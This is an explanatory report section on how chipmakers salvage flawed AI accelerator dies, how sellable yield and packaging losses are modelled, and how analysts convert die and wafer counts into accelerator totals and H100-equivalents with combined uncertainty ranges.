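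Nvidia can also use dies with some flaws outside the SMs. The full design has 60 megabytes of shared cache (fast memory on the die), 12 memory controllers and connections for six stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Both versions of the H100 use 50 megabytes, 10 controllers and connections for five stacks, so up to a sixth of each can be faulty.

Other large accelerators are sold the same way. In the table, the H100 figures come from Nvidia and the rest come from *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

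| Accelerator | Blocks in the full design | Blocks enabled | Share enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 84 | 80 | 95.2% |
| Nvidia A100 | 128 | 108 | 84.4% |
| Nvidia H100 PCIe | 144 | 114 | 79.2% |
| Nvidia H100 SXM and H200 | 144 | 132 | 91.7% |
| Nvidia B200 (two dies) | 160 | 148 | 92.5% |
| AMD MI300X (eight compute dies) | 320 | 304 | 95.0% |

Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, can't yet go in the table. Nvidia says Rubin has 224 SMs across two dies of nearly the maximum size, but doesn't say whether 224 is the number in the full design or the number enabled. Without both figures, an outsider can't tell how many faulty SMs a Rubin may have.

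It also matters whether a maker applies the allowance to each die separately or shares it across the dies in a package. AMD switches off two of the 40 blocks on each of the MI300X's compute dies, so a die with three bad blocks cannot be used in an MI300X even if its neighbours are perfect. Nvidia is more flexible with the B200. Fan and colleagues found units with 74 working SMs on each of the two dies, and others split 72 and 76, or 70 and 78. A die with ten SMs switched off can therefore go into a B200 if its partner has only two off.

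### Sorting dies into grades

Sorting usually begins while the dies are still on the wafer. The tester runs test patterns through each block and records which blocks fail. It also checks how fast the die can run at a given voltage and how much power it draws. The maker then assigns the die to a product grade, or bin, based on its number of working blocks, speed and power, and permanently disables the unwanted blocks by burning fuses, which are microscopic links on the die that can be broken only once. Some of these steps may wait until after packaging.

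In *Test and Yield Loss Reduction of AI and Deep Learning Accelerators*, Sadi and Guin (2020) propose testing chips in two stages to save time. A short test screens out chips with faults that would make them unusable, and only the rest get the longer test that sorts them by speed and throughput.

The two H100 versions differ in the speed of each SM as well as in the number of SMs. Nvidia's preliminary figures gave the SXM version 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its matrix units and the PCIe version 800 trillion. The PCIe version has 86 per cent as many SMs but 80 per cent of the performance, so each SM must run about 7 per cent slower. A tighter power limit on the card is a likely reason. A die that used too much power for an SXM module might still work well as a PCIe card.

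The number of chips sold in a lower grade is poor evidence of how many dies had flaws, because a maker can also disable working blocks. It may do this to supply customers who want a card that fits the servers they already own, or to get under the limits in export rules. A PCIe card may therefore contain a die that could have qualified as an SXM module.

### How much salvage adds to yield

To calculate the sellable yield, divide the die into an area that must be perfect and a set of identical units that can be spared. The die is sellable if the first area has no fatal flaw and enough of the units work:

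> sellable yield = exp(−D × A_fixed) × Σ C(n, k) (1 − q)ᵏ qⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to s

A_fixed is the area that must have no flaws, n is the number of units and s is the most that may be faulty. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. The chance that a unit has no flaw is q = exp(−D × a), where a is the unit's area. The first factor is the Poisson model applied to A_fixed. The sum is the binomial probability that at most s units are faulty.

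Nvidia disables SMs in pairs, so for an H100 the unit is a pair. The die has 72 pairs and the SXM version needs 66, so up to six can be faulty. If we assume for illustration that the pairs take up 60 per cent of the die's 814 square millimetres, then A_fixed is 3.26 square centimetres and each pair covers 0.068 square centimetres.

At a D of 0.1, the fixed area is free of flaws on 72.2 per cent of dies. Each pair has a 99.3 per cent chance of being sound, so dies average about 0.5 faulty pairs, and the chance of more than six is around one in a million. The sellable yield is therefore 72 per cent, against a defect-free yield of 44 per cent. At a D of 0.3, the fixed area is free of flaws on 37.7 per cent of dies. Dies average 1.5 faulty pairs, and fewer than one in a thousand has more than six. The sellable yield is 38 per cent, more than four times the defect-free yield of 9 per cent.

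In both cases, flaws in the fixed area cause almost all of Nvidia's lost dies. Six spare pairs are far more than random flaws require, as the next table shows.

| SMs the product needs | Sellable yield at D = 0.1 | Sellable yield at D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 44% | 9% |
| 142 | 66% | 22% |
| 140 | 71% | 31% |
| 138 | 72% | 35% |
| 132 | 72% | 38% |
| 114 | 72% | 38% |

The first spare pair of SMs raises yield the most, and spares beyond the third add little. If the formula accounted for everything, Nvidia could have sold an H100 with 138 SMs and lost hardly any dies, and the 114-SM version would have made almost no additional dies sellable. The typical H100 SXM must have several working pairs switched off.

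The extra margin has several plausible explanations. Nvidia had to fix the specification before it knew how well production would go, and a product that needs fewer working SMs is safer if early yields are poor. Switching off the slowest or most power-hungry blocks helps a die meet its speed and power limits. Flaws can also disable several pairs at once, which the formula does not account for.

### How much of the die can be spared

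The result depends almost entirely on the fixed area, so the 60 per cent assumption needs checking. Nvidia doesn't publish the split, but *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) models the A100 die's area component by component, partly from annotated photographs of the silicon. In the model, removing half the SMs and half the shared cache shrinks the die from 826 to 478 square millimetres. All the SMs and shared cache would then account for about 696 square millimetres, or 84 per cent of the die.

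The paper's other results imply that the cache takes up about 14 per cent, which leaves roughly 70 per cent for the SMs. That is probably a little too high here, because each SM's area in the model includes a share of the wiring that connects the SMs and of anything else the model can't place, and a flaw in shared wiring may affect more than one block. Without that overhead, the SMs take up about 63 per cent. So 60 per cent seems a reasonable estimate for a die of this kind, and if anything slightly cautious.

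An older measurement is consistent with this. *Accelerator Codesign as Non-Linear Optimization* (2017) measured a photograph of the GTX 980, an Nvidia gaming chip, and found that input and output circuits, memory controllers and similar overhead covered 103 of its 398 square millimetres. That leaves at most 74 per cent for processors and cache together. The chip dates from 2014 and has graphics circuits that AI accelerators mostly lack, so this is only a rough check.

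Cache should arguably count as area that tolerates flaws. Sadi and Guin note that makers generally handle faults in on-chip memory with spare cells and error correction. The table shows how the H100's sellable yield depends on the share of the die that tolerates flaws. Its last row counts all the cache as flaw-tolerant, using the A100 split.

| Share of the die that tolerates flaws | Sellable yield at D = 0.1 | Sellable yield at D = 0.3 |
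|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 29% |
| 60% | 72% | 38% |
| 70% | 78% | 48% |
| 84% | 88% | 68% |

An error of ten percentage points in the share changes the result by less than a tenth at the lower defect density and by about a quarter at the higher one, so an accurate area split matters more for a factory with many defects.

The share also depends on the architecture. Google's TPUs do most of their computation in systolic arrays, large grids of arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours in lockstep. Sadi and Guin explain that disabling one unit in such a grid takes more elaborate methods than disabling one of many independent processors, so the H100's 60 per cent may not apply to a TPU of the same size.

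### Flaws that take out several blocks

The formula assumes that units fail one at a time and independently. Fan and colleagues collected some evidence on this by working out the layout of 28 H200s, which use the same die as the H100. Software can't read the layout directly, because the pairs that remain after Nvidia disables the faulty ones are numbered from zero with no gaps.

The researchers got around this by launching jobs that the hardware can run only on SMs in the same cluster, and recording which SMs ran each job. A few SMs never ran any of these jobs. Because SMs in one cluster share a connection, the researchers placed these few by measuring how much each one slowed the SMs of a given cluster when all of them were reading from the cache. The procedure takes less than a minute per chip, and its results fully matched those of a debugging tool.

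On 23 of the 28 chips, six clusters had lost one pair each and two were intact. This is presumably Nvidia's preferred pattern, and any die can be made to fit it if it has at most six bad pairs and no more than one in any cluster. The other five chips each had one cluster with heavier losses. That cluster had lost two of its nine pairs on one chip, three on three chips, and four on the last.

If flaws were independent, the assumptions above would give only about one die in 200 with three or more faulty pairs in the same cluster, even at a D of 0.3, but Fan and colleagues found four in 28. The most likely explanations are that flaws tend to occur close together on the wafer, or that one flaw in circuits shared within a cluster can disable several pairs. However, the sample is small, and Nvidia may have had other reasons to switch off working pairs in those places.

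When one flaw can disable a whole cluster of SMs, the number of clusters each product requires matters more. The SXM version of the H100 needs all eight, so a die with a dead cluster can't be used for it, even if everything else works. The PCIe version can have "7 or 8" clusters, according to NVIDIA, so it can use a die with 126 good SMs and one dead cluster. The A100's full design has eight clusters but the product has seven, so every A100 can have one dead cluster. A lower grade therefore salvages more dies than the binomial calculation implies, although how many more depends on the area of the shared circuits, which isn't public.

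Nvidia may also limit how many of a B200's 12 disabled SMs can be in the same half of the chip. Customers can split a B200 into separate partitions, and Fan and colleagues noticed that one standard partition always offers 70 of the 80 SMs in its half. If all 12 disabled SMs could be in one half, Nvidia could promise only 68. The researchers suggest that Nvidia accepts at most ten in either half. A pair of dies with 148 working SMs could then still fail to qualify as a B200.

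### Wafer-scale chips

Cerebras's WSE-3 could not exist without salvage. At a D of 0.1, a chip of its size has 46 fatal flaws on average, and the chance of a perfect one is effectively zero. Cerebras's *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) explains that the design has about 970,000 tiny cores, of which the product uses 900,000. Connections can be rerouted around a dead core to a spare one nearby. The current version, the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same area and number of active cores, according to Cerebras's *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026).

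Cerebras measures tolerance of flaws by the area lost to each one. A WSE-3 core covers about 0.05 square millimetres and an H100 SM about 6.2. Cerebras compares a wafer of 72 H100-sized dies with a wafer carrying one WSE-3, both at a D of 0.1. The wafer of H100-sized dies has 59 flaws and loses 361 square millimetres, 164 times as much as the WSE-3 wafer, which has 46 flaws and loses 2.2.

The figure of 6.2 square millimetres is too large for a single SM, because it comes from dividing the area of the whole die by the 132 enabled SMs. Cerebras acknowledges this, noting that other circuits may take up as much as half of a die. If SMs occupy 60 per cent of the H100, each covers 3.4 square millimetres. But Nvidia disables SMs in pairs, so a flaw in one takes 6.8 square millimetres out of use, and the comparison is still fairly accurate for flaws that land in an SM.

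The comparison leaves out flaws that land elsewhere, which matter much more. On the same assumptions, they ruin 28 per cent of H100 dies, or about 19 of the 67 on a wafer. That is some 15,000 square millimetres, over 40 times the loss that Cerebras counts. The problem would be far worse for Cerebras if its chip had any sizeable area that couldn't be spared. At this defect density, 63 per cent of WSE-3 chips would be sellable if 1 per cent of the chip's area had to be perfect, and only 10 per cent if 5 per cent had to be. So nearly everything on the wafer, including the wiring, has to be redundant.

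The WSE-3 has about 1,500 spare cores for every expected flaw. This must be partly because a spare is useful only near the faulty core it replaces, so the designers had to spread spares over the whole wafer. Cerebras says its yields are comparable to those of ordinary chips but doesn't give a figure. It also claims that 93 per cent of its silicon is in use, the highest share among leading AI accelerators. By number of blocks, AMD's MI300X has a higher share, at 95 per cent.

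### Defect-free yield and sellable yield

For an H100-sized die at a D of 0.1, 44 per cent of the dies on a wafer are free of defects, and Nvidia can sell 72 per cent. Either figure can correctly be called the yield. Sadi and Guin use "yield" to mean the share that can be sold, but the meaning is often unclear in press reports.

In 2024, Chosun Biz, a Korean business daily, reported that four out of five dies SMIC made for Huawei's Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, were defective. For *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Tom's Hardware ran the Korean text through several automatic translators and got two different meanings. Some versions said that four out of five chips were unusable, while others said that four out of five had defects, in which case Huawei could still sell many of them with some cores disabled or at lower speeds. Tom's Hardware added that the Korean reporter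 might not have understood the distinction.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the die can be spared and that Huawei allows enough faulty cores for the binomial factor to be close to one. Under the formula, the sellable yield is then the defect-free yield raised to the power of 0.4. The main die of the original Ascend 910 measured 456 square millimetres, and Tom's Hardware thinks the 910B's is slightly larger. A wafer has about 123 sites for dies of the original size.

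| What "20 per cent" means | Implied D (per square cm) | Defect-free yield | Sellable yield | Sellable dies from 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share without defects | 0.35 | 20% | 53% | 646,000 |
| Share that can be sold | 0.88 | 2% | 20% | 246,000 |

One reading gives 2.6 times as many chips as the other. Tom's Hardware favours the higher figure, arguing that nobody would keep making processors at a total yield of 20 per cent because it would make no financial sense. That argument is weaker for Huawei than for most companies, since US export controls restrict its customers' access to alternatives and Huawei may be willing to accept heavy losses.

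The implied defect densities are better evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC made the 910B on the same process as a Huawei phone processor. At a D of 0.88, only 30 per cent of dies the size of the Kirin 9020 would be free of flaws. At 0.35, 62 per cent would be, which is much closer to Epoch AI's figure of 70 per cent for that phone chip. The reading that implies a D of 0.35 therefore seems more likely. However, Epoch AI's figure is an assumption, and the report rests on a single chain of unnamed sources that nobody outside SMIC and Huawei can check.

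Confusing the two kinds of yield also causes errors in calculations that start from a reported figure. If an estimator treats a sellable yield of 72 per cent for the H100 as defect-free yield, the Poisson model gives a defect density D of 0.04 when the true value is 0.1. Yield estimates for other dies based on that density will then be too high. Similarly, adding an allowance for salvage to a figure that already includes salvaged dies counts those dies twice.

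### More certainty about chips, less about performance

Salvage makes the number of chips less sensitive to the defect density (D), the factor that outsiders know least about. If D could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the number of defect-free dies on 10,000 wafers of H100s varies by a factor of five, from 58,000 to 297,000. The number of sellable dies, which includes salvaged ones, varies by a factor of less than two, from 252,000 to 484,000.

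The choice of yield model also matters less. At a D of 0.3, switching from the Poisson model to a negative binomial with an α of 2 raises the H100's defect-free yield from 9 to 20 per cent, but its sellable yield only from 38 to 45 per cent. In both cases the reason is that the yield formula now includes only 40 per cent of the die's area.

Selling flawed dies as lower grades means that chips of the same design can differ in computing power. By Nvidia's preliminary figures, a batch of H100 dies sold half as SXM modules and half as PCIe cards has 10 per cent less computing power than the same number sold entirely as SXM modules. An estimator who knows the number of wafers and the yield therefore still needs to know the mix of grades. That mix can shift with demand, and a factory whose dies have many flaws is likely to produce more of the lower grades.

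The maker also sets the requirements for a sellable die and can change them. In the H100 example at a D of 0.3, lowering the requirement from 142 to 132 SMs would raise the yield from 22 to 38 per cent. To an outsider this would look like better manufacturing, although the wafers would have just as many defects. The maker can also tighten the requirements. Fan and colleagues list 60 megabytes of cache for the H200, the full amount in the design, whereas the H100 needs only 50. A die with a dead section of cache could then be sold as an H100 but not as an H200, even though both products need 132 SMs.

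*A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* suggests that makers could sell dies they now discard as separate products for running language models. The paper simulated an A100 with half of its SMs and half of its cache removed, running part of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The reduced chip kept 95 per cent of the full die's performance on average, because generating text is limited mainly by how fast the memory can deliver data. With long prompts and short answers, it kept only 80 per cent. An estimate of computing power based on SM counts would treat such a chip as half a full die, far below its usefulness for that work.

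Sadi and Guin propose leaving some faulty arithmetic units switched on. In their simulations of image-recognition networks, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent when 5 per cent of the units had faults. Manufacturers would sell flawless chips at a premium for uses such as self-driving cars, and the rest for work that tolerates small errors. Today's much larger models may not tolerate faults as well, and buyers may not accept chips that give slightly wrong answers. A company that can't get enough good chips has more reason to try this approach.

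## From working dies to counted accelerators

A million working compute dies are enough for a million Nvidia Hopper accelerators, which use one each, but only 500,000 Blackwells or Ascend 910Cs, which use two, or 125,000 AMD MI300Xs, which use eight. The number of finished accelerators is lower because some packages fail.

### When a "chip" is a die and when it is a package

"Chip" and "GPU" can mean either a single die or a finished package, and Nvidia has used both meanings. In 2025 it announced a rack of its Rubin accelerators as the NVL144, counting dies. In 2026 it renamed the system NVL72, counting packages, as Epoch AI notes. Both names refer to a rack of 72 accelerators with two compute dies each.

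In late 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs outside China, but he was counting dies. Each Blackwell package has two dies, so Epoch AI converts his figure to three million accelerators. Hopper packages have one die each, so his figure of four million Hopper GPUs is also the number of accelerators. The combined total is therefore seven million accelerators, although Huang's two figures add up to ten million GPUs.

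### Why makers test dies before assembly

Manufacturers usually can't recover the good dies and memory from a failed package, so they test dies first and assemble only those that pass, called known-good dies.

Suppose a maker has a million die sites and a sellable yield of 72 per cent, the earlier estimate for an H100-sized die at a defect density of 0.1. Each package holds two dies and eight memory stacks, as Blackwell does, and assembly succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the maker tests the dies perfectly before packaging, it puts the 720,000 good ones into 360,000 packages, of which 342,000 work. If it doesn't test them, it puts all million dies into 500,000 packages. Both dies are good in only 52 per cent of those packages (0.72 × 0.72), and after assembly failures, 246,000 accelerators work.

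| Testing before assembly | Packages assembled | Working accelerators | Memory stacks scrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every faulty die | 360,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Finds 95% of faulty dies | 367,000 | 335,000 | 252,000 |
| None | 500,000 | 246,000 | 2,030,000 |

The middle row treats tests as imperfect, following Graening and colleagues. About 1.9 per cent of the dies that pass are faulty, so only 91 per cent of the packages work, even though assembly still succeeds 95 per cent of the time. An estimator who takes a packaging yield from a factory's final test needs to know whether that yield includes losses from bad dies that the first test missed.

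Skipping the test loses a larger share of accelerators as the number of dies in each package rises. If a share y of dies is good and each package holds n dies, using untested dies produces yⁿ⁻¹ times as many working accelerators as using perfectly tested ones. At a yield of 72 per cent, skipping the test produces 72 per cent as many accelerators with two dies per package and 10 per cent as many with eight.

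Tests can also show which imperfect dies would work together. *DT-MATCH* (2026) points out that a die may have several connections to its neighbours, each with its own defects and spare capacity, so whether the die is usable depends on its partner. Nvidia's B200 already allows some matching, because its two dies share one allowance of disabled processors. In such designs, sellable yield depends partly on how well the maker pairs its dies.

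### How many packages survive

Epoch AI uses a packaging yield of 95 to 99 per cent for CoWoS-S, the mature form of TSMC's process. Hopper, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators use this form. Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, which joins the dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon interposer. The yield of CoWoS-L started lower and improved through 2025, but Epoch AI still models it as lower than that of CoWoS-S because the process is newer and more complex.

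Larger packages tend to have lower yields because more things can go wrong. In the model by Graening and colleagues, every electrical connection has to bond and every die has to be aligned, so the package's yield is the product of the individual chances of success. If each part has a 99.5 per cent chance of being attached correctly, a Hopper package with one compute die and six memory stacks has a yield of 96.6 per cent. The yield falls to 95.1 per cent for a Blackwell package, with two dies and eight stacks, and would be 88 per cent for a package with 25 parts. The 99.5 per cent is illustrative, but packages are getting larger. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans to go from packages 5.5 times the reticle limit in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

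Manufacturers can limit the losses. *Chiplet Actuary* favours making the package's wiring first and attaching the dies last, so that the maker can discard faulty wiring before attaching good dies to it. Designers can also include spare connections. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* notes that UCIe, an industry standard for linking dies, already provides for these spares, which add very little cost.

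Blackwell's early problems show how hard it can be to tell die losses from packaging losses. In August 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had changed the Blackwell GPU's mask to improve production yield, as The Next Platform (2024) reported. Huang later said the flawed design had worked but had a low yield, and that the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault, according to TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*. It is unclear from either statement whether the dies failed before or after assembly. Epoch AI treats the mask change as the fix for CoWoS-L's low yields, which is plausible because a die's top layers carry the contacts that join it to the package. If so, each failure also wasted a second die and eight memory stacks. Nvidia planned to begin increasing production in the following fiscal quarter, after the mask change, so earlier yields are a poor guide to yields on the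 later wafers.

Huawei's packaging losses appear to be much higher. Industry sources told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that about 75 per cent of Ascend 910Cs survived packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. At that rate, a million good dies make 375,000 accelerators, compared with 475,000 to 495,000 at CoWoS-S yields. Tom's Hardware applies the 75 per cent to Huawei's AI chips in general, but the passage it quotes is only about the 910C. The single-die 910B may well have a higher packaging yield. Epoch AI assumes 80 per cent for both chips when estimating how much memory Huawei has used.

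### One die, several products

Even a perfect count of working dies doesn't determine the number of accelerators if the maker uses the same die in different products. Reusing a die saves money, because the company pays for one design and one set of masks. *Chiplet Actuary* models a die used in three products with one, two and four dies each. Making 500,000 of each product, or 1.5 million devices in total, takes 3.5 million dies.

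Huawei's Ascend 910B has one die, and its 910C has two of the same kind. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. All 805,000 together would need about 1.46 million dies, not counting dies lost in packaging. If they were all 910Bs, they would need little more than half as many.

An estimator also has to check whether a reported product mix refers to dies or accelerators. If Huawei splits a million dies equally between the single-die 910B and the two-die 910C, it gets 500,000 910Bs and 250,000 910Cs, or 750,000 accelerators. If it instead makes equal numbers of the two accelerators, the same dies make only about 667,000. Packaging losses reduce both totals.

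In other cases the mix changes what the accelerators can do but not how many there are. Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20 share one design and have one die each. The H200's main improvement over the H100 is having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, while the H20 is a much weaker version made for China to comply with export rules. Huawei packages the Ascend 950 die with either of two kinds of memory. The 950PR is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes mostly computation. The 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory), which helps with generating the answer.

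### Converting accelerators into H100-equivalents

To add up accelerators of different power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents:

> H100-equivalents = number of accelerators × performance of each ÷ performance of an H100

Epoch AI measures performance as the maximum number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, without counting the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. The H100's figure is 1,979 trillion. Huawei's Ascend 950 is rated at about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format used in this comparison, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit performance instead. The H100's 16-bit figure is 989 trillion. Epoch AI cites ratings of 780 to 800 trillion for the 910C, and the lower rating makes it 0.79 of an H100.

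The H20's rating uses a different unit, total processing performance, which US export rules use. It multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The H20's rating of 2,368 corresponds to 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100.

The table shows what a million working dies could become, ignoring packaging losses. It uses a 16-bit rating of 320 trillion for the 910B, which Epoch AI describes as the most commonly quoted figure.

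| Use of one million dies | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: all H100s or H200s | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Nvidia: half H200s, half H20s | 1,000,000 | 575,000 |
| Nvidia: all H20s | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Huawei: all 910Bs | 1,000,000 | 324,000 |
| Huawei: half the dies in each product | 750,000 | 359,000 |
| Huawei: all 910Cs | 500,000 | 394,000 |

Using Huawei's dies in 910Cs instead of 910Bs halves the number of accelerators but raises their total computing power by 22 per cent. The gain is uncertain because ratings for different versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. At 400 trillion, a million 910Bs would slightly outperform 500,000 910Cs.

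### Huawei's 2026 production in both units

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Its breakdown by product reproduces that total.

| Product | Accelerators | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total | Memory bandwidth each (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 | 3.2 |
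| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 | 4.0 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 | 2.6 on average |

Converting to H100-equivalents greatly changes the comparison with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, and Huawei would make about a quarter as many. But Nvidia's would be equivalent to 23 million H100s, and Huawei's to less than 4 per cent of that number. Huawei's output rises by 88 per cent from 2025 in accelerators, but by only about 66 per cent in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 for 2025. The average Ascend becomes less powerful on this measure because many of the new ones are 950s, which have much smaller dies than the 910C.

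H100-equivalents leave out memory, so the 950PR and 950DT count the same, and Huawei could switch dies from one to the other without changing the total. In Epoch AI's mix, the 950PR accounts for half of the accelerators and 43 per cent of the H100-equivalents, but only 31 per cent of the memory bandwidth. For work limited by memory, Huawei's chips therefore differ more in usefulness than the total of 880,000 H100-equivalents suggests.

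The measure also assumes that every chip achieves the same share of its rated speed. The 910C's rated speed is 79 per cent of an H100's, but researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that it performs only 60 per cent as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Using 60 per cent for the 910C alone would reduce Huawei's total to about 800,000. Software can make an even larger difference. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

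### Dies that wait for packaging

Dies can wait months or years before a maker packages them, so a year's wafers and a year's accelerators may not match. To allow for this, an estimator needs the stock of dies at the start and end of the year:

> dies packaged = stock at the start + new working dies − stock at the end

Suppose a company makes a million good dies in its first year but has enough memory for only 600,000 single-die accelerators. The next year it makes 500,000 more dies and gets enough memory to use them and the 400,000 left over. If no dies are lost in packaging, it finishes 600,000 accelerators in the first year and 900,000 in the second. An estimate that counts only each year's new dies would be 67 per cent too high for the first year and 44 per cent too low for the second, although the two-year total would be right.

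Company accounts give some evidence of these stocks. Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of work in process in January 2026, a category that includes bare dies and partly assembled accelerators from all its businesses. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of the unfinished AI accelerators (range 55 to 82 per cent) had reached packaging and that the rest were still bare dies. It bases this on dies spending one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging and final assembly. With steady production, those times imply that 11 to 33 per cent were bare dies, which puts Epoch AI's central figure of 30 per cent near the top. The share of bare dies would be higher if a company deliberately stored them.

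Companies record inventory at manufacturing cost, which can be far below the selling price. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 finished H200s in inventory at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they cost $3,480 each to make, or about $2.4 billion in total. Dividing that total by $25,600, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for Hopper in 2025, would give only 95,000 accelerators.

A stock of dies may not correspond to a fixed number of future accelerators. SemiAnalysis describes a "die bank" of foreign-made dies that Huawei could use in either the 910B or the 910C. Before packaging losses, each million dies could become anywhere from 500,000 accelerators, if all went into the 910C, to a million, if all went into the 910B. Huawei could make that choice long after the wafers left the factory.

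## How the uncertainties combine, with Nvidia as the test case

The conversion formula multiplies its factors, so their errors multiply too. An estimator who assumes 20 per cent too many AI wafers and a yield 20 per cent too high will overstate the number of accelerators by 44 per cent. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The uncertainty in the final count therefore depends on how large each error could be and whether the errors tend to go in the same direction.

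### Adding errors as logarithms

If a foundry completed 100,000 wafers and used about 10 per cent of them for AI dies, the other values from the first worked example again give 171,000 accelerators. Suppose the AI share and the sellable yield are each known within a factor of 1.5, meaning that the 90 per cent range runs from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5. That range is 6.7 to 15 per cent for the share and 40 to 90 per cent for the yield. Suppose also that the packaging yield is known within a factor of 1.1 and the number of die sites within a factor of 1.05.

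Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

> ln(accelerators) = ln(wafers) + ln(AI share) + ln(die sites) + ln(sellable yield) + ln(packaging yield) − ln(dies per accelerator)

This helps because the variance of a sum of independent quantities (variance is the average squared distance from the mean) equals the sum of their variances. If the errors in the logarithms roughly follow bell curves, the 90 per cent ranges combine in the same way:

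> ln K = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …]

Each k is the factor within which one input is known, and K is the factor for the total. The four squares are 0.164, 0.164, 0.009 and 0.002, which add up to 0.340. The square root is 0.583, so K is 1.79, and the range runs from 95,000 to 306,000 accelerators.

If all four errors go the same way, the factors multiply, and the total is known only to within a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.05, or 2.6. That gives a range of 66,000 to 444,000. An estimator who multiplies all the low values together, and then all the high values, gets this wider range. If the errors are independent, it is too wide, because it would contain the true value about 99 per cent of the time instead of 90.

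| Factor | Known within | Share of the variance | Total known within, if this factor were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of wafers | 1.5 | 48.3% | 1.52 |
| Sellable yield | 1.5 | 48.3% | 1.52 |
| Packaging yield | 1.1 | 2.7% | 1.78 |
| Die sites per wafer | 1.05 | 0.7% | 1.79 |

Because the formula squares each error, the two large ones, in the sellable yield and the AI share, account for nearly all the variance. Measuring the packaging yield perfectly would therefore hardly reduce the uncertainty in the total, whereas measuring the sellable yield perfectly would reduce it from a factor of 1.79 to 1.52, with the error in the AI share remaining. Knowing the sellable yield within a factor of 1.25 would achieve most of that reduction, bringing the uncertainty to 1.61. If the sellable yield and the AI share were both known exactly, the total would be known within a factor of 1.11.

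The method is less accurate for a factor close to 100 per cent. A packaging yield of 95 per cent can't be 1.1 times higher, because that would exceed 100 per cent. The effect is small here, but the same problem with a sellable yield of 80 per cent would noticeably distort the top of the range.

### When the errors aren't independent

The AI share and the yield may be wrong in the same direction, for example when both figures come from the same overoptimistic source. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the total in the example is known to within a factor of 2.03, compared with 1.79 if the errors are independent. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the factor is 2.27.

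Errors can also offset each other. Suppose an analyst estimates the number of AI wafers by dividing known sales by an assumed yield. Anyone who then multiplies those wafers by the same yield will get the original sales figure back, even if the yield was wrong. The result looks precise because the sales figure is, but it provides no information about the factory.

The uncertainty in an estimate of a country's total stock of accelerators depends on whether the errors in different years are correlated. The table shows how uncertain the four-year total is when each year's yield is known to within a factor of 1.5 and everything else is known exactly.

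| Errors in the four yearly yields | Same output every year | Output doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| The same error every year | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Half the variance shared | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| Separate error each year | 1.23 | 1.29 |

Separate errors partly average out, though less so when production grows quickly, because the last year then dominates the total. A shared error doesn't average out, so if half the variance is shared, adding more years cannot bring the factor below 1.33. Mistaking defect-free yield for sellable yield is a shared error, because it biases every year's count in the same direction. Noise in a press leak about one month is closer to a separate error.

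An error shared across years distorts the growth rate less than it distorts the counts. If the assumed yield is 30 per cent too high in two successive years, both counts are 30 per cent too high, but the growth rate between them is correct.

Timing errors affect annual totals even less. If an estimator assigns wafers to the second quarter that belonged to the third, the second quarter's count is too high and the third's is too low, but the year's total stays the same. Epoch AI cites such errors as a reason to trust its annual figures more than its quarterly ones.

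### Monte Carlo sampling

Real models have too many inputs, with too many different shapes of uncertainty, for the square-root formula, so modellers use a Monte Carlo simulation instead. The computer repeatedly picks a random value for every uncertain input, favouring likelier values, and calculates the result. With 10,000 AI wafers, one draw might combine a sellable yield of 52 per cent with a packaging yield of 93 per cent, which gives about 145,000 accelerators. The next might combine 71 and 97 per cent, which gives about 207,000.

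Epoch AI repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. That many draws is plenty, because chance variation moves the estimated 5th percentile by only about 0.2 of a percentile in either direction.

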